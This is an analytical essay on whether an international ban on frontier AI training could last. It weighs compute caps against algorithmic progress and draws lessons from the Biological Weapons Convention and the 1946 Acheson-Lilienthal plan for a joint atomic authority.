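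The 2026 Claude models provide a real value for the formula. Most of them took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the draft treaty's ceiling is 10²⁴, so *D*/*C* for those models is below 100. If research kept cutting the compute needed by a factor of three each year, somebody could legally train an equivalent from scratch in about four years or less. The day after Anthropic released its figures, backslashN (2026), a member of the forum LessWrong, called them really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute, in *backslashN's Shortform*. Another member, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, and that Anthropic's strongest models may well have taken more than 10²⁶. Both points are fair, because the figures lower most estimates of the compute used for today's models but don't establish how much a superintelligence would need.

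### Jumps and other methods

Steady progress would at least give governments years of warning. Scher and colleagues are especially worried about sudden jumps, which might give almost none. In the formula, an unexpected invention that cuts the compute needed by a factor *J* makes the cap fail ln *J*/ln *g* years sooner, so a single discovery takes more time off a ban that has successfully slowed research. If methods were otherwise improving threefold a year, another invention as large as the transformer (*J* = 7.2) would make the cap fail 1.8 years sooner. If a ban had slowed the improvement to 1.5 times a year, the same invention would make it fail almost five years sooner.

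The most recent jump came with reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the research group's capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Figures from Kaplan, reported in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), help to explain why. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but they score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, brought large gains of this kind. Scher and colleagues singled out inventions that get more capability from these later stages, or from running a finished model, as a major risk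 to their treaty. Such an invention could also improve models that people have already downloaded, which no government can recall.

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and found that it could usually detect a doubling in the speed of AI progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of simulations where nothing had changed. The method needs a regular supply of test results from new frontier models, which a ban would cut off. Inspectors would instead depend on the supervised training runs that the draft allows. If models from these runs turned out more capable than their size suggested, the inspectors would know that methods had improved in spite of the ban.

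No other approach has yet rivalled deep learning at building general-purpose AI. If one succeeded on ordinary hardware, counting chips would hardly help monitors. Scher and colleagues define AI broadly in their draft treaty partly for this reason. A treaty that banned only machine learning could encourage researchers to look for methods just outside its definition.

### Why a cap might last longer than the formula suggests

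The formula treats *g* as fixed, but a ban would slow the research that determines it, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which spending on compute also produces algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in compute slows algorithmic progress too.

A simple rule gives some idea of the size of this effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

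(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a ban cut the compute available for experiments to a tenth and left the number of researchers unchanged, progress would run at about 35 per cent of its former speed. A threefold yearly improvement would fall to about 1.5-fold, and the cap with a thousandfold margin would last roughly 17 years instead of six. The rule describes a leading AI company in a boom, so it may not hold for a banned field, but less compute would surely slow progress.

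Research labour includes work done by AI. By the same rule, a 6.6-fold increase in labour would cancel out the effect of the tenfold cut in compute, and a treaty that lets people run existing models freely might allow such an increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes about 80 per cent of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because Anthropic probably expanded its research compute at the same time, and concludes that limits on research compute would be more effective than METR's figure implies. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

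Some progress also depends on scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one design is only 1.1 times as efficient as its predecessor in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP, but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. The transformer seems to behave this way. Its advantage over the design it replaced grows with model size, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. Companies measure most of their progress on huge models, so the gains available to somebody under a low cap could be smaller than sixfold or even threefold. Ho and colleagues raise the same possibility but say they lack the data to test it. A ban on large experiments would probably also stop researchers from discovering some of these designs, because the designs look like failures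 at small scale.

Both effects favour an indefinite ban over a permitted joint project, at least on this point. The project's lawful research keeps *g* high, and any method that leaks helps people outside it. Under Plan A, licensed companies would keep working and have to publish their algorithmic advances. One participant in the discussion of Anthropic's figures concluded that undeclared projects would be easier than Plan A's forecasters had assumed, and that their planned pause could not last as long.

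### What it takes to keep up

Governments could lower the cap as methods improve. Anthropic proposed something similar in June 2026, when it began recommending that rules for large AI developers apply from 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the higher threshold would miss some capable models, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But Anthropic's threshold would trigger regulation rather than a ban, and lowering a ban's cap every year is harder, especially where the United States and China must both agree.

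Governments would also have to inspect more and more places as they lowered the draft treaty's limits. To keep pace with a threefold annual improvement, they would have to cut the ceiling from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP within about four years. The draft leaves models below 10²² FLOP unrestricted because they have so far appeared harmless. The limit on undeclared clusters would have to fall from sixteen H100s to one in two and a half years. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2025, which many university departments and small firms could afford. After that, governments would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this, and consider it morally undesirable to try.

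Scher and colleagues therefore put much of their hope in restricting research. This would reduce *g* itself, and the formula shows why that matters more than the level of the cap. It would also require monitoring people, through the interviews and job tracking in the draft. They think this burden could fall on a small group, since so few people have the necessary skills, and they point to existing limits on publishing nuclear research. Supervising training runs would provide another check, because an unapproved method in the code would be evidence of forbidden research. But if AI systems can do the research, tracking human experts would miss much of it.

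Limits on hardware could spare people some of this. Scher and Thiergart find it particularly promising to have inspectors restrict the data that can flow in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still answer users' questions with an existing model, but it could not join efficiently with other groups to train a new one. Inspectors could check the connections without reading anybody's code. The method would stop working once a single group of 128 chips was enough to train a dangerous model.

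A more drastic treaty could dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country that wanted to break out might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would greatly lengthen the response window. Such a treaty might also be less intrusive than their draft, because inspectors would have fewer machines to examine. But people would lose the AI they already use, so Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and accept more inspection.

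Governments could also measure something other than compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan objected that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, and would rather combine a score for the finished model's capability, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A limit on capability doesn't weaken as methods improve, but inspectors can apply it only after somebody has trained the model. Kaplan also wants outside auditors working inside the companies, but a government would find a rival power's auditors much harder to accept there than in a data center.

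### The advocates' own answer

People who campaign for a ban don't claim that monitoring can work indefinitely. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known book-length case for a ban. On a page of its online supplement titled *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they answer, "No. Some other off-ramp will be needed." They argue that research probably can't be stopped completely, and that with enough time somebody would find much cheaper methods or get around the ban. They are particularly worried that scientists studying existing models could learn enough to build more efficient ones long before they learned enough to align them.

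Yudkowsky and Soares would not want a permanent regime even if it were possible, and they guess that it would take draconian control over what people think and do. Alexander disagrees with them about permitted outlets but reaches a similar view. He argues that once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, rivals who distrust each other can no longer verify any deal, so they should get what they want from it within a few decades.

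Plan A's forecasters would spend the time using closely guarded AI systems to solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares would instead wait for biotechnology to make people much more intelligent, so that future researchers might get superintelligence right at the first attempt. If the technique worked only on embryos, the first of those researchers would need more than twenty years to grow up and train, so a ban would probably have to last thirty years or longer. A cap with a thousandfold margin would last thirty years only if methods improved by no more than about 26 per cent a year, a fifth of the speed implied by a threefold annual gain. On Greenblatt's rule, that would require cutting both research labour and research compute by roughly 80 per cent for three decades.

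## The Biological Weapons Convention: half a century of a ban without inspections

Governments have already banned one dangerous technology everywhere, with no end date and no permitted project for anyone. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 forbids its members to make weapons out of germs and toxins. The worst violation, by the Soviet Union, began at about the time of signing, and nobody has found one on that scale since the Soviet Union collapsed. Biology has advanced enormously in the past fifty years, so this record seems to count against the idea that bans wear out as the forbidden thing gets cheaper and more useful.

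### What the members promised

The treaty opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of germ weapons, whereas the 1972 treaty bans having them. Two more countries joined in 2025, bringing membership to 190, according to *Biological weapons and health security threats* by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

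Under Article I, members must never develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in types or quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Because the rule depends on purpose, a flask of anthrax kept for vaccine work can be legal while an identical flask kept for weapons is illegal, and an inspector who looked at both might see no difference. A cap on AI compute is easier to check, because inspectors can count operations without knowing their purpose.

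Article IV requires each member to enforce the ban at home. In return, Article X gives members the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses of biology. Under Article VI, a member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation, even one into its own conduct. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, accusing the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with Russia.

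The negotiators left inspections out of the convention. The Soviet Union would not accept them on its territory, and the United States did not insist, partly because President Richard Nixon had already unilaterally given up American germ weapons in November 1969. A few UN officials in Geneva support the convention, and members can choose to send in yearly reports about their laboratories. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) describes the treaty as essentially a gentleman's agreement.

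### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and, with the United States and Britain, kept its official copies. Shortly after signing it, Soviet leaders ordered a huge expansion of their germ weapons programme. They set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drugs enterprise and did real medical work alongside its secret weapons work. By the late 1980s the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, working on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

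Two of the motives matter for any later ban. Senior Soviet biologists had told the leadership that genetic engineering, then new, would make much better weapons, so the forbidden technology had just become more attractive. Many people in the programme also assumed the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's renunciation. The United States had in fact stopped, but without inspections it had no good way to prove this.

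An accident in Sverdlovsk exposed the programme in April 1979. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that workers at a military anthrax plant removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, and that the machines then ran for several hours. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths. Witnesses put the deaths at about 105, and the true number is uncertain because the KGB reportedly destroyed most hospital records. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting*, which uses the outbreak to test a disease-warning system, counts 68 deaths among 77 confirmed cases and notes that as little as a few milligrams of spores may have caused them all.

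American officials asked for an explanation in March 1980, during the treaty's first review conference. Moscow replied that people had eaten contaminated meat. Anthrax does infect livestock, and several Western scientists found the explanation plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to give up germ weapons.

Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had meanwhile kept tissue samples hidden from the KGB. The samples showed that the victims had breathed in the spores. In 1992, after the Soviet collapse, Meselson took a team to the city to interview families and work out where each victim had been in the daytime during the first days of April. Their study, published in *Science* in 1994, showed that most had lived or worked in a narrow band about four kilometres long, running south from the military compound. Farm animals had died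 along the same line, in villages up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, so contaminated meat sold around the city could not explain the pattern of deaths.

Establishing this took fifteen years, and the researchers got in only because the Soviet Union, which had hidden the evidence, had collapsed. Western governments had learned the size of the programme in 1989 from Vladimir Pasechnik, a defector who had run a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. Boris Yeltsin, the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the accident, admitted the violation as Russia's president in 1992 and ordered the work to stop.

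Later that year, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to inspect one another, but the visits went badly. On an earlier visit, in January 1991, Western experts had seen large fermenters and what looked like a chamber for testing explosives, but their hosts had insisted that everything was for medicine or defence. Under the new agreement, Russian inspectors asked to see American and British drug plants, including some owned by Pfizer, whose managers worried about trade secrets. When the talks reached military laboratories, Russia refused to open its own, and the process gradually ended in the mid-1990s. The American government still accuses Russia of running an offensive programme, and Russia makes similar accusations in return.

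### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq signed the treaty in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, after losing the Gulf War. In between, it filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin. The ceasefire terms gave UN inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country, but it still took them four years to get a confession. Their best clue was that Iraq had imported far more of the nutrient used to grow bacteria than its hospitals could need.

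South Africa was a full member of the convention when its apartheid government began Project Coast in 1981. The programme was small and mostly produced poisons and germs for killing individual opponents. It ended with the regime, and the public learned the details at Truth and Reconciliation Commission hearings in 1998. As in the Soviet case, a change of government exposed more than any procedure in the treaty had.

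### The attempt to add inspectors

After the Cold War, the members tried to add the missing verification. In 1991 they asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether it was technically possible. The experts judged that no single method would be enough but a combination would help. BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* (2011) similarly distinguished the kinds of compliance that inspectors can check with some assurance from those they can't.

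Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. By 2001 the chairman had a text of about 200 pages. It would require members to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories. A new organisation would send inspectors to these sites from time to time and could investigate others on request. Governments still disagreed about how intrusive the visits should be and about export controls, which some developing countries saw as a breach of the promise in Article X.

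In July 2001 the United States rejected the whole draft protocol. Its negotiators argued that inspections would miss a determined cheat while exposing the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories. The first argument is hard to dismiss, because inspectors in Iraq had much greater powers and still struggled for years. Supporters of the protocol had a more modest aim. They wanted to make lying harder by forcing a government with something to hide to keep its story consistent across declarations and repeated visits.

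Dando and Whitby (2025) cite an account of the American decision in which officials in Washington disagreed about whether the protocol was beyond repair and nobody seriously studied an alternative. They also repeat the common observation that some governments that had seemed to stall in the negotiations became keen advocates of verification once the United States had made sure it would not happen. The Obama administration did not revive the protocol, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Obama Bioweapons Strategy Skirts Verification Protocol* (2009) reported.

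### The position in late 2026

The deadlock lasted until 2022, when the members created a working group with 60 days of meetings over four years. Its subjects include verification, scientific advice and peaceful cooperation. The group works by consensus, so any delegation can block the result. In February 2026 delegates complained that this amounts to a veto, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026), a report by Richard Guthrie, an independent observer of the talks.

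The working group was meant to finish in December 2025 but ran out of time, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records, and the annual meeting that should have acted on its report lasted one day because Russia blocked the agenda. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of the text by the end of the August 2026 session. Iran and Russia had raised most of the objections in recent sessions. The hardest remaining disputes include export controls, which NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also calls deeply contested. The Italian ambassador, who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process might implode. A few delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum would work better, and Guthrie considers the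 1925 Geneva Protocol the obvious choice.

The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. The members will then set dates for the review conference due in 2027. Even if the members agree on the draft, its only step on verification would be to set up another working group to develop possible measures, some of which might be legally binding. They would just be starting to discuss an inspection system, a quarter of a century after the United States rejected one that was nearly complete.

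On 23 September 2025, President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel thought this a real opening because the United States had long resisted verification, but doubted that AI could fill the gap by itself. Little came of it in the following months. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by an observer who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years, describes the one public event at which American officials explained the idea. An under secretary of state listed ways AI might help, such as filling in the voluntary reports, flagging worrying research and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Verification came up in the last paragraph of the speech, without any mention of AI. In August 2026 the American delegation was questioning the words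 "legally binding" in the draft.

New agreements in this field look no easier to reach. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) dismissed as disconnected from reality calls for a treaty to stop people using AI to make biological weapons.

### Has it lasted?

| Sense of "lasting" | Record since 1975 |
|---|---|
| The text stays in force | Excellent: 51 years, 190 members and no withdrawals |
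| The members comply | Poor: the Soviet Union cheated from the start, South Africa joined in later, and accusations continue |
| The weapons stay unbuilt | Mixed: one enormous arsenal and a few small ones, but no wide spread and no known large-scale use in war |

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares the convention's exit terms with those of several other treaties. A member may leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but no member ever has.

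The third row is the one that matters for durability, and whether the ban has failed depends on what counts as failure. If one member's arsenal is enough, the ban had failed by the time it entered into force, but if only large-scale use counts, it has held for 51 years. A ban with a yearly failure rate of 2 per cent would survive that long about 36 per cent of the time, and even one with a 5 per cent rate would do so about 7 per cent of the time. So even if only large-scale use counts, the record can't establish a rate anywhere near the third of 1 per cent that a dependable thirty-year AI ban would need.

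The chance of a major breach seems to have been highest in the treaty's first few years and to have fallen after 1992, which doesn't fit the idea of steady erosion. However, the members did become less able to improve the treaty. They nearly agreed on inspectors in the 1990s and have come nowhere near agreement since.

### Why it survived

One common explanation is that germ weapons are not very useful. Nathan Paxton, in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, calls them potentially devastating and cheap, but unpredictable and slow compared with other weapons. A general who releases a contagious disease can't be sure it will stay on the enemy's side of the border. Nixon's decision supports this explanation, since he gave the weapons up more than two years before anyone signed the treaty. The Soviet expansion counts against it, as do American trials in the Pacific in the 1960s, which suggested that clouds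 of germs could infect animals over very large areas.

Nuclear weapons made the decision easier. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled the president explaining that if anybody used germs against the United States, it would reply with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence may explain why the United States and Britain gave up biological weapons, but the Soviet Union wanted them despite having thousands of nuclear warheads. It also can't explain the restraint of the great majority of members, which have no nuclear weapons and might have seen biological weapons as a cheap substitute, as Iraq did.

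Moral revulsion explains more of these cases. The idea of spreading disease on purpose disgusts people almost everywhere, and the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026) connects this disgust to the weapons being indiscriminate. No government today openly claims to have biological weapons or defends a right to them. Revulsion did not stop the Soviet programme, but it forced the leadership to hide it, which was expensive and slowed the work.

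The least flattering explanation is that the treaty requires so little that nobody needs to leave. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has inspectors, but remains a member of the BWC, although the US government accuses it of having a germ weapons programme. A state that wants such weapons loses nothing by staying in. This is probably the main reason for the perfect record in the table's first row. It can't explain why so few states built the weapons, since a treaty without inspectors does little to stop them. Low military value and revulsion together seem to explain that best.

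If states have avoided biological weapons largely because the weapons had little military value, the treaty has not yet faced a hard test, and progress in biology could still bring one. Soviet leaders thought that genetic engineering had changed the value of these weapons. In August 2026 the chairman of the working group pointed to reports that AI had designed viruses never seen in nature. Weapons that were easier to control would be more tempting, and the treaty's members would still have the same text they had in 1975.

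### The defensive exception

Even this ban permits some of the work it was meant to prevent. Article I allows pathogens for protective purposes and does not mention research. Scientists have to grow a germ to make a vaccine against it, and they may want to find out what an enemy could build so they know which vaccines they need.

*The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* describes how, before the treaty, Soviet scientists made a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax resistant to antibiotics so that doctors could give patients the vaccine and antibiotics together. The same skill could produce a lethal strain that antibiotics would not cure, and the paper infers that the Soviet Union had probably made one. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* notes more generally that protective research on such a germ can closely resemble weapons research.

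The United States has also tested the convention's limits. In September 2001, weeks after the US government rejected the protocol, *The New York Times* reported on several secret American projects. In one, the Central Intelligence Agency built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. In another, a Pentagon agency assembled a small germ factory from ordinary commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do it. Officials called the projects defensive, and they may well have been, but American intelligence would have treated identical work in Russia as strong evidence of a violation.

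In the weeks after that report appeared, someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and politicians and killed five people. The FBI concluded that the culprit was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's defence laboratory, who died before any trial. Some scientists still doubt this. If the FBI was right, the deadliest germ attack in American history came out of the defensive research that the treaty permits. The attack also led the government to raise its spending on biological defence to several billion dollars a year. As a result, many more people now handle dangerous germs under the treaty's exception for defensive work, even though the treaty's wording has not changed.

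Outsiders have trouble judging such work because they have to judge the intentions behind it. Paxton describes how Anthropic tried to do this in September 2026, when it reported on people who had misused its AI in ways that could support weapons development. The company considered whether the work involved pathogens that could cause a pandemic, how capable the AI model was, the user's country and institution, and any attempt to hide an identity. Its filters still let one case through, because the research was dual-use and openly about weakening a pathogen. A state with real laboratories and a plausible health ministry would be even harder to judge.

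An AI ban would need a similar exception if it let researchers train powerful models to learn how to control them. A numerical ceiling would help limit that exception, because inspectors can check whether a training run exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP whatever its purpose. They would find it harder to determine whether a study of how models improve themselves was a safety project.

### What carries over to AI

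The Soviet case shows that a great power can run an enormous secret programme for years and deny it successfully even after an accident kills dozens of people. Insiders did more to expose it than inspectors did, which is a good argument for the asylum that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty offers to whistleblowers. The Soviets believed that America was cheating, which suggests that states need a way to prove their own innocence as well as to catch others. The BWC's members have failed to add inspectors in half a century, and that is a strong reason to write them into an AI treaty at the start. The draft's Executive Council might adapt faster than the BWC's members because only two governments would have a veto at first, though they are the pair most likely to disagree.

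AI is easier to monitor than biological weapons for now, because large clusters of advanced chips are much rarer than fermenters. As that advantage shrinks, an AI ban would resemble the BWC, because people could do banned work at small sites with ordinary equipment that also has permitted uses.

A single violation would also have different consequences in AI. The Soviet Union could build its biological arsenal without causing a catastrophe, because the weapons stayed in storage unless somebody decided to use them. People who hold the hard-alignment view believe that building a superintelligence is itself the catastrophe. A ban that one large member broke for twenty years might pass as a partial success in biology, but on their view it would be a complete failure in AI.

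Above all, the members of the BWC gave up very little. They renounced a weapon that many of their generals did not want, and kept all of peaceful biology, with a promise of help in developing it. Finke likens the dangers of AI to those of nuclear and biological weapons, but finds the forgone economic benefits more like those of environmental rules. A closer equivalent to an AI ban would have been a treaty that froze genetic engineering in 1975. Its members would have gone without genetically engineered insulin from the 1980s on and messenger-RNA vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic. It is hard to imagine 190 states joining such a treaty, or none of them leaving.

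## How a permitted joint project could keep states in

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues for a worldwide halt but lists the slower arrival of AI's benefits among the drawbacks. A joint project might require less sacrifice from its members, because they would share the results of the work they forbid elsewhere.

Supporters have several reasons to expect such a project to keep its members:

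- Members would receive benefits that they would lose by leaving.
- A government with its own scientists in the shared laboratory would worry less that a rival was secretly ahead.
- AI researchers would have lawful work, so fewer would be tempted by unlawful work.
- Inspectors would keep up with new methods, because their own agency would be inventing them.
- Any large project outside would be illegal whatever its purpose, so nobody would have to prove bad intentions.

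Most of this argument is eighty years old.

### The plan of 1946

In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the US government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, how to control atomic energy. The committee gave the problem to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority. The best-known of them was Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb. The consultants expected only to list options, but after seven weeks they recommended a single plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

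The consultants concluded unanimously that a treaty against atomic bombs would fail, even with inspectors to enforce it. Much of the work that leads to a power station also leads to a bomb. A country with its own mines and reactors could therefore obey the treaty for years and still be close to a bomb, and its neighbours would have only its word that it would go no further. Since it could build a bomb in secret and use it without warning, the neighbours would have reason to start secret programmes of their own. This fear could destroy the treaty even if every country had intended to comply when it signed.

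The consultants didn't think inspectors could remove that fear. A single plant for separating uranium would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank, see industrial secrets and keep track of where scientists worked. The people being inspected would feel constantly accused of bad faith, and Americans would probably resent this as much as anyone. Able scientists would not want the job, which the consultants compared to serving in the squads that enforced Prohibition. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind, and then they couldn't search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they didn't know.

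They also considered suppressing all work on atomic energy, including research, which is the closest thing in their report to an indefinite AI ban. They rejected it because it would waste a new source of power and new tools for medicine, and because they believed that trying to control curiosity leads to secret police and wars.

They instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would control the world's uranium, own every plant that made material fit for a bomb, and be the only body allowed to study atomic explosives. Governments and companies would keep the safer work, under licence where necessary. They could use radioactive materials in medicine, operate small research reactors, and run power stations on fuel leased from the Authority. The Authority would treat this fuel before leasing it, to make it hard to use in a bomb. About half of all atomic power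 would come from the Authority's own plants.

This would make the inspectors' work much simpler. An unauthorised uranium mine would be a "red light" as soon as it opened, and inspectors would not need evidence of what the ore was for. The Authority's engineers would visit licensed reactors to give technical advice and would learn more there than ordinary inspectors could. A country that diverted fuel from a licensed power station might need two or three years to make a few bombs, which would give other countries a long time to respond.

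The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among countries. It could not defend them by force against their host countries, but a country that seized the plants on its own soil would gain no great advantage, because its rivals could seize the ones on theirs.

All this depended on uranium being essential to making a bomb. The consultants wrote that control would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. They wanted a system with a reasonable prospect of working for a decade or two, and they expected to redraw the line between safe and dangerous work as knowledge grew. Advanced AI chips are a comparable bottleneck for now, but each improvement in methods makes them a little less necessary.

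### The Soviet refusal

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it before he did. He added guaranteed punishment for any country that broke the rules, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto that punishment. The report had left open when the United States would stop making bombs, but Baruch said it would stop only once the system of control was working.

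On 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. The Soviet Union would keep its veto. At the end of the year the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet participation. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

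Even on its original terms, the Acheson-Lilienthal plan was probably a poorer opportunity to avoid a nuclear arms race than the Nuclear Museum suggests in its introduction to Acheson (1946), *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the letter that accompanied the plan. Stalin's bomb project was already under way. Barnard and colleagues had also assured American readers that the United States would be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed during the transition, and a Soviet reader could see that this would put the Soviet Union at a disadvantage.

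The Authority was never set up, so nobody knows how long it would have lasted. The consultants may also have been too pessimistic about inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves reactors under national control and relies on inspectors to check them, and it is still in force.

### The same idea for AI

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) applied a similar plan to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of the work people do. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to train a model with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, the same ceiling that Scher and colleagues later chose for their ban. It would begin with models no more capable than those of the time and try to make them provably safe. It would slowly move on to more capable models if it succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait for new ideas.

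Members would share the results equitably, starting with scientific discoveries, especially in medicine, which cost almost nothing to pass on to one more country. Later they would share the income from general-purpose systems. Small countries would also get some influence over a technology that a few companies now control. Many countries would join the moratorium, but only carefully vetted scientists would enter the laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues think the economic benefits and added safety would attract even states that had no access to the research. Members that broke the rules and states that never joined would face export controls on chips. The proposal does not address the politics.

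*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) combined MAGIC with a worldwide compute cap, so that the laboratory could study how to control powerful AI without having to win a race. *A Narrow Path*, the 2024 plan from Miotti's group ControlAI, begins with a prohibition. Strict measures would keep everyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, and new international institutions would then keep those measures from collapsing under geopolitical rivalry. One of these institutions is a shared laboratory called GUARD (Global Unit for AI Research and Development). In the online discussion of the plan, a reader suggested that the industry might accept it more easily if GUARD sold shares and subscriptions. Companies and investors would then also have a stake in the arrangement, but they would have a reason to press for faster development.

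*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) proposes that states allow very high-risk AI only inside a joint laboratory, and prohibit AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until there are sufficient safety measures. A joint laboratory of this kind could exist alongside a ban on superintelligence if someone could tell in advance which of the two categories a system belonged to.

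More recent proposals put less emphasis on going slowly. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Robinson, Segerie and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a group of "bridge powers" build frontier models together for the sake of their sovereignty and economies. Without a ban elsewhere, such a project would be one more competitor in the race.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, includes a ban in its tentative plan, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and they would forbid training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP unless the project approved them. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies, pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as anyone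 would otherwise attempt, and eventually build superintelligence. Forethought accepts that this could bring AGI sooner, in exchange for a lead big enough to let the project slow down at dangerous moments.

### Advantages that a ban could share

Some of the arguments from 1946, such as the "red light", favour a joint project over licensed development but do little to show that it would outlast a ban. Under a ban, any training run above the ceiling would be just as illegal as an unauthorised mine. Inspectors would have more trouble under licensed development, where they would have to tell a permitted run from a forbidden one of the same size.

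A ban could also give experts something to do. Notes on *Article IX* of the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues mention the International Science and Technology Center, which paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research and grew out of an American programme to dismantle Soviet weapons. Governments could likewise pay AI researchers to work on medicine or on understanding existing models. Many would still prefer frontier research, so a joint project would have some advantage. But MAGIC would monitor its scientists' private lives, enforce secrecy with the threat of prison, and forbid them to work on similar projects after they left, so some of the best would surely refuse to join.

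The argument about inspectors' knowledge is stronger. Under a ban, inspectors would mostly see approved methods, and they might not recognise an important new one in a company's code. The 1946 consultants wanted the Authority to study atomic explosives for much the same reason. Members of a ban could keep a small research team for this purpose, but the team would be looking for the methods the ban was supposed to leave undiscovered. A joint project would discover more of them, and some might leak.

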